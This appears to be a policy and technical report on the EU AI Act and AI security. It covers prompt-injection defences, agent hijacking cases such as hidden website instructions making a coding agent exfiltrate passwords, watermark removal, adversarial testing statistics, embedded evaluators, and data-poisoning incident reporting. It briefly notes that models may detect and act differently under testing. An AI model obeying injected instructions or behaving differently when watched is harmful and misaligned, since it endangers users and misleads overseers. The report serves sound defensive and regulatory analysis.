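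Even if some injections will always get through, a developer can limit the damage they do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without human supervision have at most two of three abilities in any one session: reading untrusted text, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or sending information out. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can see the company's files should not be able to send anything without approval.

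Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe a stricter design called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to find a client's address in some meeting notes and send the client a report.

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It never reads the notes, so nothing in them can add a step.
2. A second model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools, so it cannot act on any instruction it finds there.
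3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before the report goes out, the software applies fixed rules. A rule might require the user's approval for any address that came from an untrusted document.

The agent completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. That drop of seven percentage points seems reasonable for an agent with access to confidential files. Despite the guarantee, the notes may still contain a false address, and the user may approve it without looking, since people who approve dozens of actions a day tend to stop reading them.

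Even without such a design, an ordinary price rule would have protected the vending machine. In its own offices, Anthropic had not given the agent a way to pay for purchases, so the agent always had to check with a person before buying, but it could still set prices. If the till had refused any price below cost, except for up to $50 of free goods a week, the journalists could have talked the agent into giving away no more than $150 of goods in three weeks.

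Limiting a model's actions helps less when the attacker only wants a particular answer from it. Hidden text in a CV, for example, can raise an applicant's score even if the screening model has no tools. The provider could convert each CV to the text a human reader would see, or compare the score with one from a second system that does not use a language model. Limiting actions also does not stop jailbreaks, because the design relies on the user's request being trustworthy.

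Such limits matter because models still follow some injected instructions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published with the model in November 2025, reported one test in which injections succeeded about 5 per cent of the time when the attacker had one attempt and about a third of the time when the attacker had ten. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, but even a much lower success rate leaves a risk when an agent reads thousands of web pages, because attackers get many attempts.

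### Whether the AI Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act suits agents badly because it assumes that a product has a stable purpose. Article 15 requires a system to resist attacks only if its intended purpose is high-risk, and many agents don't meet that condition. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes neither selling snacks nor writing software. Yet Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's programming agent Antigravity to collect a user's passwords and code and send them out.

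Their other main complaint is that deployers have some of the lightest duties, even though they often have the most control over what a manipulated agent can do, because they decide which tools and permissions it gets. Even for high-risk systems, deployers mainly have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Providers must design systems so that people can oversee them, but on Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, deployers don't have to put the specified oversight measures into practice.

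They add that Article 15(5) lists attacks on data, models and inputs at particular points, whereas a hijacked agent can cause harm through a long series of innocent-looking actions. This problem seems less serious, because the general wording of Article 15(5) covers such manipulation however many steps it takes.

The classification problem may also be smaller than it looks. Under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues welcome, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A company that advertises an office agent as able to handle recruitment could not avoid the high-risk duties by excluding recruitment in its terms of service. If the provider does exclude recruitment throughout its materials and a customer uses the agent for it anyway, the customer can become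 the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with all the duties that involves.

Providers can also bind deployers of high-risk systems through their instructions, which Article 26 requires those deployers to follow. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this duty extends to complex oversight arrangements, but a list of the tools and permissions an agent may have is an ordinary instruction. For models, the code of practice requires signatories to test with the kinds of tools they expect agents to have. Gardhouse and colleagues call the code's approach to performance risks comparatively comprehensive.

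There is also a case for not regulating the vending machine agent, since its operators chose its permissions and bore the loss, and so already had good reason to be careful. That reasoning fails when the harm falls on others. If a small firm's email agent obeys a hidden instruction and forwards clients' files, the clients are harmed because of permissions they never agreed to. The GDPR requires the firm to secure any personal data in the files, but nothing in the AI Act requires it to restrict the agent. The criticism of deployers' duties is therefore right for agents that are not high-risk but can harm outsiders. A short rule requiring deployers to grant only necessary permissions and have a person approve irreversible actions would close most of that gap.

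### Marks on AI-generated content

Some people will obtain fake images and text despite any safeguards, and most generators will produce convincing content for anyone who asks. Article 50 of the AI Act therefore requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that they are artificial. The marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The duty has applied to new generators since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December 2026. It does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing.

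A provider can attach a signed label to a file, recording which program made it. These labels are hard to forge, but screenshots do not carry them and many websites remove them. The alternative is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues set out a method for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, here of equal size, and the software makes words on the "green" list more likely. A detector with the key counts the green words, G, in a text of T words and calculates

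z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which shows how far the count lies above what chance would produce. Suppose the detector reports a mark when z exceeds 4, which happens by chance in about one unmarked text in 30,000. If three quarters of the words in a marked text of 200 are green, z is 7.1, and the detector finds the mark easily. If someone rewrites the text so that only 120 words are green, z falls to 2.8 and the detector misses it. In a text of 800 words with the same share of green words, z is 5.7. A marked sentence of 20 words scores only 2.2 even before anyone edits it. No setting of the threshold can make such a mark reliable for short messages.

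*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) found that after people had thoroughly paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark. Attackers who study a particular watermark do much better. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that, for under $50, they could remove or forge leading text watermarks more than 80 per cent of the time.

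Attackers can also remove image watermarks. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports removing more than 90 per cent of the marks made by one particularly resilient method. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that no watermark can withstand every attacker who can judge the content's quality and make small changes that usually preserve it.

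Under Article 50, a mark that a determined expert can remove may still be lawful. A provider that does not mark its content would find it hard to plead technical difficulty, since Google tested its SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality that users noticed. "Robust" can reasonably be read to mean that a mark should survive what ordinary users do to content, such as compressing or cropping an image or changing a few words. The provider should test these changes and publish separate results for short and long texts.

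Marks on AI-generated content need separate tests for forgery, because a mark that is hard to remove may be easy to copy. A politician could add a forged mark to a genuine recording and then dismiss the recording as AI-generated. Content without a mark may still be AI-generated, since it may come from a downloaded model whose user switched the marking off. Newsrooms and courts should therefore treat the result of a check for a mark as one piece of evidence about where a file came from.

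## Testing resistance to attack and deciding whether it is enough

Many published defences for image classifiers and language models did well in their developers' own tests but failed when others attacked them. A provider that has to show "appropriate" protection under Article 15 of the AI Act needs a test that would reveal such a failure before release. It also has to decide what result is good enough, because the Act requires it to set thresholds in advance but doesn't specify them.

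### The testing procedure

Clause 11 of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, covers testing and has a separate heading for each kind of test. The examples on the right show what each could mean for a tool that uses a language model to score CVs.

| Heading in clause 11 | Example for a CV tool |
|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance testing | How many false hiring records it takes to change the rankings |
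| Adversarial testing | Whether a crafted CV gets a higher score |
| Confidentiality testing | Whether an outsider can recover past applicants' data or the tool's hidden instructions |
| Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Whether a known weakness of the underlying model changes a result |
| Composite and red-team testing | Whether an attacker who combines several routes succeeds |

Other headings cover the events that require a new test, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. The whole clause is about four pages long, and the acceptance criteria share a page with red-team testing and the start of the next clause. That leaves little room for product-specific thresholds, so providers will probably still have to set their own.

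The provider of the CV tool could proceed as follows.

1. Describe the attacker: what they want, what they can change and what they know. An applicant wants an interview and controls one file. An advice company that prepares thousands of CVs also sees which ones succeed. The provider should assume that both know how its defences work, because manuals, trial accounts and former employees can all give that away.

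2. Fix the acceptance criterion before the first attack. It should state what counts as a success, how many attempts the attacker gets and the highest success rate the provider will accept. Here, success could mean that hidden text raises a CV's score by at least ten points out of 100. Suppose employers using the tool receive 20,000 applications a year, 200 of which contain hidden instructions. If the provider decides that no more than two of these should succeed, the limit is 1 per cent per attacked application.

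3. Choose attacks for every route the attacker could use. For a CV, these include white text on a white background, instructions in the file's metadata, instructions in another language and text inside an image.

4. Run the attacks on the whole system, set up as customers will use it, with the file converter, any filters and the cutoff for an interview.

5. Let the attacker adapt. The testers look at what failed, work out why and try again, within a budget of hours or queries that they state in advance.

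6. Compare the results with the criterion. If the system fails, the provider should repair it and test it again with attacks that the repair team has not seen, since a repair will nearly always stop the attacks it was designed for.

A provider that sees the results before it chooses the threshold will be tempted to pick one that it has already met.

### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is

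(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is about 5 per cent. So after 300 failures, the highest plausible success rate is about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For other runs with no successes, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Successful attacks | Highest plausible success rate |
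|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Small tests can also fail systems that meet the required limit. A system with a true attack success rate of 0.3 per cent is well within the provider's limit of 1 per cent, but it has only a 41 per cent chance of getting through 300 attempts without a successful attack. If the provider makes 1,000 attempts and allows up to four successes, the test enforces the same limit, but the system passes 82 per cent of the time.

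To judge whether the upper limit on the success rate per attempt is low enough, the provider must also know how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the provider would have to stop each attacker after five tries. It would have to apply this cap per person rather than per account, because an attacker with 20 accounts would otherwise get 100 tries. If the provider cannot enforce the cap and an attacker gets 100 tries, the success rate per attempt must be no higher than about 0.05 per cent, and demonstrating that would take about 5,800 test attempts without a success.

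All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts seldom are. If one job advertisement in a hundred is vulnerable and the others are safe, the average success rate is 1 per cent, but 100 attempts against a safe one will all fail. Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.5 probably shows a mild form of this. At a success rate of 5 per cent per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would have succeeded 40 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was about a third.

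An attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than the formula predicts. Rate limits then help more than the calculation suggests, because they give the attacker fewer chances to learn as well as fewer chances to get lucky. But they don't stop an attack that someone has already perfected and published, since anyone who copies it needs only one try.

The testers' own attempts can also be related to one another. Suppose their 300 attempts consist of 30 techniques, each worded in ten ways, and all the wordings of a technique succeed or fail together. The test then provides only as much evidence as 30 independent attempts, and even if every attempt fails, a true success rate as high as 9.5 per cent remains plausible. A test report should therefore give the number of distinct techniques as well as the number of attempts.

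When testers adapt their attacks as they go, their attempts are not a random sample, so no confidence limit applies to them. The useful result is how much effort the first success took, in hours, queries or money, which the provider can compare with what an attacker would gain. If an attack takes forty hours of expert work, that may be adequate protection when the gain is one job interview, but not when an advice company could sell the technique to thousands of applicants.

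### How tests mislead

The most common fault is to test the system against a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers often reuse sets of jailbreaks and injections that worked against earlier models when first published. They consider language-model defences to be worse tested in this respect than image defences were ten years ago. They also want testing to include human attackers.

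*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests a range of defences on a small language model, first with fixed attack templates and then with programs that observe each result and revise the injection. For each defence, it records the most successful attack of either kind. The average success rate rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that had performed best against the templates let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. The percentages might differ for a larger commercial model, but a provider that tests only with templates should expect the attack success rate it measures to be too low.

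A provider can also choose a metric that understates the effect of an attack. Suppose a tumour detector examines 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour. Without an attack, it finds 45 of the tumours and correctly clears 940 of the 950 healthy scans, so its accuracy is 98.5 per cent. An attacker then alters the tumour scans, and the detector finds only five of the tumours. Its accuracy is still 94.5 per cent, because most scans are healthy and the attacker did not alter those. A report that accuracy fell by four percentage points would be true, but it would omit that the share of tumours found fell from 90 to 10 per cent.

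Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. Fairness researchers call choosing whichever metric gives the best result "fairness hacking", and the same practice when testing robustness could be called "robustness hacking". The AI Act leaves some room for it because providers choose the metric. A provider can guard against suspicion of this by choosing the metric together with the acceptance criterion and basing the metric on the error an attacker would want to cause.

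Testing a model apart from the rest of the system can make the system look weaker or stronger than it is. A language model on its own may follow hidden instructions in a fifth of CVs, while the finished tool never does, because its file converter discards text that people cannot see. Another model may not follow instructions in a CV when markers show where the CV begins and ends, but do so once the converter has removed the markers. The provider needs to test the whole system to know what attackers can do today. Testing the model alone is still useful because it shows what would happen if someone found a way past the converter.

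Companies can also run many tests and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case involving Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models, and the site did not require it to publish all their scores. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored about two standard errors above its true level. The Arena measures popularity, not resistance to attack, but selective reporting can distort a security test in the same way. If attacks on a system succeed 1 per cent of the time, the system has a 5 per cent chance of withstanding 300 attempts. If its provider can repeat the test ten times and report the best result, the chance rises to about 40 per cent. An assessor should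 therefore ask for a dated test plan and the results for every version tested.

Language models may also detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has shown in joint work with OpenAI that this affects how they behave, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

### Fixed benchmarks or thresholds for each use

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could write one threshold for all high-risk systems. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that such a threshold would mean very little, because robustness depends on which result has to stay stable and what might disturb it. They compare two studies of software that looks for disease in medical images, where neither team's test would have been much use to the other. In one, deliberate tampering with tissue slides was a plausible danger,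 so the researchers tested a kidney-cancer model with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the other, the danger was a change of patients, so the researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones.

The consequences of errors also differ. A filter that keeps harmful videos away from children should block some harmless ones to be safe, while a shop may accept false alarms if its cameras catch more thieves. Tamponi and colleagues therefore want a general standard for principles and vocabulary, further standards for particular fields, and a repository of recommended tests to which providers can propose additions. The Commission's request to the standards bodies partly supports this proposal because it calls for specifications for particular uses where relevant.

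Writing specialised standards would take a long time because each field would need its own, and the general standard on cybersecurity is already late. Until they exist, a provider allowed to adapt the test to its context could also adapt it to suit its product.

The case for fixed benchmarks is that a provider, a customer and an authority can all repeat the same measurement and compare the results. Article 15(2) of the Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, tried to show that the Act's duties can be benchmarked. They observed that lawmakers deliberately write broad duties to leave judges some discretion, and that engineers then don't know what to measure. So they translated the duties into technical requirements for language models, collected a benchmark for each requirement where they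 could, and ran the benchmarks on 12 models.

Their results support both sides. The smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, which is the kind of comparison a buyer would want. The benchmarks for capabilities were thorough, but many of the others, such as those for privacy, were too simple and brittle to give conclusive results. For some duties, including explainability, the researchers found no suitable tool.

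Several benchmarks already exist, and their uses differ.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Limits as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | How well image classifiers withstand standard attacks | Small changes to pixels, not stickers or cropping |
| WILDS | Accuracy on data from new places or groups of people | Concerns accidental changes, so it supports Article 15(4) but not 15(5) |
| AgentDojo | Resistance of agents with tools to prompt injection | The built-in attacks are fixed, so testers have to add adaptive ones |
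| COMPL-AI | Language models against many of the Act's duties | Not an official test of compliance |

Tamponi and colleagues note that the Act does not settle what counts as an appropriate benchmark or who should maintain it. They also warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. A legal threshold tied to one could therefore become too easy to meet long before the standard could be changed.

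### Whether red teaming is theatre

Red teaming seems to avoid the problem of ageing benchmarks, because people can invent new attacks as they go. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues questioned how much it proves. They examined a number of exercises in the AI industry and the research literature, and found that the exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, in what the testers attacked, in the people and resources involved, and in what the company did with the results. They accepted that companies may do useful red teaming in private, but argued that offering it as the answer to every possible risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety that changes little.

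Some proposals for checking compliance don't set a standard that adversarial testing must meet. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) break the Act's duties down into activities that an assessor can verify. The only activity they list for resistance to attack is examining whether adversarial testing takes place to uncover vulnerabilities. They intend the list as a starting point, not a complete set of rules, and it includes no pass mark. An assessor who checked only that testing took place would accept an afternoon of casual prompting as readily as three months of expert work.

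There is also strong evidence for red teaming. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, people beat every defence they faced. A regulator that dropped red teaming as too vague would lose the method most likely to find a serious weakness. A better response to Feffer and colleagues is to make the exercise informative. The report should name the system and version, the testers' access and expertise, the hours they spent, what would have counted as a failure, every success, and what the provider changed afterwards. An exercise is only for show if no possible result could have delayed the release, however skilled the testers were.

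The dispute over thresholds also looks easier to settle if the test method is decided separately from the acceptable number of successful attacks. A general standard could fix the confidence level and the way distinct techniques are counted, and require separate results for each kind of attack and a stage in which attackers adapt. People who know the field could then decide how many successful attacks a year a hospital or an employer can tolerate. Benchmarks would serve as a minimum, since a product that fails against old, public attacks is plainly not ready, though passing shows only that it resists those attacks.

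### Who does the testing

The provider's own staff know the system best. They can look inside the model, test every version and repeat tests quickly. But their colleagues are waiting to release the product, which gives testers a reason to stop after a week of failed attacks. The AI Act allows providers of some high-risk systems to assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to attack the product.

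Hired outsiders bring other methods and are less attached to the product. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, letting outside teams apply their own methods. These testers still depend on the provider for access and time, and often for payment. They can usually only send prompts to the model, so they may find a jailbreak but cannot tell whether anyone at the company noticed the attempt or would have closed the account.

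Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) takes this criticism further, objecting that outside evaluators often get only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some dangers arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers everywhere the model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

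Anthropic and OpenAI both began to allow something like this in the autumn of 2026. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Evaluator | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR publishes its own findings; Anthropic can require some redactions |
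| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Public reports, which may explain the limits of the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety-related material, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore shows the material to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions. According to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legal advice and details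 of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. If a company used confidentiality as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result, its own evaluator could therefore object publicly.

The scope is narrower at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, including Goodfire, and sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research says its freedom to explain the conditions and limitations of its work is an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of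 the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The pilots' limited terms support that criticism, although OpenAI may still extend them.

Both companies had wanted more control over what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said the companies feared for their trade secrets, particularly that embedded staff might carry information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The fear is reasonable, but the information a company most wants to protect can be what shows how risky a model is. A list of redaction categories only helps if it is narrow enough to leave that information in.

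Independence remains the weak point, because the companies choose their evaluators and no law requires them to continue the arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announces a further partnership to attack models and test their safeguards, acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) relays the view of Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

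The three arrangements in the table mostly test whether models misbehave on their own, and focus less on whether outsiders can manipulate them. The same terms would work equally well for testing manipulation, and a small company can write most of them into an ordinary contract. The provider of the CV tool could give a hired tester the full system, a description of its defences, written permission to attack it, and enough time to adapt its attacks. The contract could list in advance what the provider may redact. It could also let the tester tell customers how many attacks it tried, how many succeeded, and which parts of the system were off limits.

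## Documenting compliance, reporting attacks and liability

The provider of a high-risk system needs the tester's report to show that the product meets the AI Act. An authority can also ask for the report after an attack, and an injured person's lawyer may obtain it through a court. The Act's documentation requirements apply from December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties, but a provider that starts selling then will need records of training and testing from well before that date.

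### What a provider must keep on file

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before selling the system and to keep that documentation up to date. The provider must store it for ten years. Several other records are also relevant to manipulation.

| Record | What it should contain about manipulation | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Security measures, chosen metrics and all test reports, dated and signed | Authorities and any outside assessor |
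| Instructions for use | The robustness and cybersecurity that the tests support, and what could lower them | Deployers |
| Automatic logs | Events that help to trace a failure | Provider, deployer and, on request, authorities |
| Monitoring plan | How the provider will notice new attacks after sale | Authorities and any outside assessor |

The file must include all test reports, so a provider that ran ten tests must include all ten reports, even if it was satisfied only with the last result.

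The instructions for deployers must describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could weaken the system's protection. For a CV tool, a useful entry might state that four of 1,000 CVs with hidden instructions gained ten points or more, that the test did not cover text inside images, and that the result no longer holds if the employer switches off the file converter. An employer learns almost nothing from a sentence like "the system is protected against adversarial attacks". Because instructions leak, the provider should describe the weakness in them without including the text that exploits it. Working attacks belong in the technical documentation, which authorities must keep confidential.

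Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is a short time for detecting data poisoning, because a backdoor can sit unused for a year before anyone triggers it. A provider that retrains often should keep every released version of its model, and a record of the data used to train each one, for much longer.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets smaller firms use a simplified form for the technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept, but the firms still have to meet the same requirements. The Commission must also publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

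Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk keep a similar file describing their evaluations, including any adversarial testing, and the results. The AI Office can ask to see it.

### Who checks the product before sale

For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own product. It checks its documentation and quality management against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Some products need an outside assessor, called a notified body in EU law.

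| System | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and other Annex III uses, except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires |

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments keep this option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or official specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Because prEN 18282, the cybersecurity standard, is delayed, a company may have to pay a notified body to assess its product.

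Notified bodies that already assess products under sector laws may also assess the AI in those products, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. In their applications, they must name the technologies they can assess. AI agents fall under a separate code for emerging technologies, which should discourage a body that knows only image classifiers from certifying them.

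Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the requirements the standard covers, and an authority can rebut that presumption with evidence, for instance from its own attack on the system. Under Article 82, the authority can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Codes of practice carry less weight than standards. The European Parliament and Council describe them as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity, although a model developer may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance.

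A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that it planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so a provider that documented a plan to retrain its model every month can do so without a new assessment. This is sensible for legitimate updates, but it means no outsider checks the model after someone has poisoned the data.

### One poisoned update, three sets of deadlines

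Suppose a provider sells a CV-screening tool in 2028, part of which runs on employers' own computers. The provider retrains the tool monthly on recent hiring decisions. In February, an attacker uses a contractor's stolen password to add several hundred invented records in which employers rejected nearly everyone with a career break. The tool learns this pattern in the 6 March update and marks down parents returning to work, most of them women. On 20 March, an employer notices that its shortlists contain hardly any mothers and calls the provider, which finds the false records on 24 March.

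Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Any one of these is enough (*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, 2024). Indirect harm counts, so sex discrimination in hiring fits the definition even when the system causes it through an employer's decision.

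The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or the deployer became aware of the incident, which here means 4 April. An employer that waited ten days to share its suspicion would leave the provider only five days to report.

The limit drops to ten days for a death and to two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several EU countries. If employers across Europe had installed the March update, the provider might have to report by 22 March, before it knew the cause. It can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

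Under Article 73, the company must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Restoring February's model, which the company will want to do at once, could be such a change. The safest course is to stop the tool immediately, save the poisoned model and its data, notify the authority and only then restore the earlier model.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter deadlines. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that they apply to actively exploited vulnerabilities and to severe incidents affecting a product's security. An incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect important data or functions. The poisoned update probably qualifies. If the provider became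 aware of the break-in on 24 March, it must send the national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning by the 25th and a fuller notification by the 27th.

If the tool runs on a frontier model, the model's developer must itself report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out. In this case, the false records were in the CV company's data and the developer's model worked normally, so the developer probably has nothing to report. If an attacker had broken into the developer's systems and poisoned the model, the developer would have had five days to report it.

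| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Completes an incomplete first report |
| Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
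| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours, then a full notification within 72 hours | Final report within a month for a severe incident, or 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited vulnerability |

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 explains what counts as a serious incident and how the duty to report one interacts with reporting duties under other EU laws. In August 2026, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft. Providers have time to wait for the final version because Article 73 has little to apply to until the high-risk rules start.

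### An attack that nobody has to report

Suppose instead that the attacker invents records that favour graduates of one training company. For three weeks, those graduates rank a few places higher on the shortlists, and some employers interview weaker candidates. Nobody is injured and no protected group does worse.

Article 73 does not apply, because the attack has caused none of the listed harms. The developer of the underlying model does not have to report the attack under the Code either. The Cyber Resilience Act could apply, because an incident can count as severe under that law without having caused harm. But that law covers products and the remote services they depend on, so a CV tool that employers use only through a website may fall outside it. In that case the provider can repair the model without reporting the attack to any of these authorities.

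Other laws fill part of the gap. The GDPR requires companies to report many personal data breaches within 72 hours. Altering real applicants' records without permission counts as a breach, but adding records for invented people may not. Employers could also require the provider, by contract, to tell them about any successful attack.

Without such a report, other companies that use the same contractor get no warning. A duty to report any successful manipulation of a high-risk system, with a short form for harmless cases, would fix this without much extra work. The duty should exclude failed attempts, because a popular service may face thousands of them a day.

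As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to report incidents.

### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) provides compensation for some victims of attacks. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault, and it treats AI and other software as products, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that this date is a correction of the original text, which gave 9 December.

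Suppose someone poisons an update to tumour-detection software, the software misses a patient's cancer, and the delay in treatment harms her. She can claim against the manufacturer if the software was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people were entitled to expect. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether software is defective. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a criminal contributed to the damage. It also cannot rely on the software having been sound when the hospital bought it, because the manufacturer controlled the update. It may try to recover the money from the attacker if the attacker can be found.

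The patient still has to prove a defect, and a successful attack is not enough to do so, because no complex model is immune to manipulation. If the manufacturer limited who could edit the training data, checked each update and used the defences experts would expect, a court may find that the product was as safe as anyone could expect. The parties are therefore likely to argue mainly about the product's security.

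The technical documentation matters here too, because courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. A signed report showing that the manufacturer knew of a weakness and released the update anyway would greatly help the patient. The AI Act requires such reports for high-risk systems, and missing records are a poor defence, though some lawyers may be tempted to advise against writing them.

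A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That will be hard for familiar attacks, because research on data poisoning goes back to 2006, but it could work for a completely new technique. Finland does not allow this defence, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it for most products.

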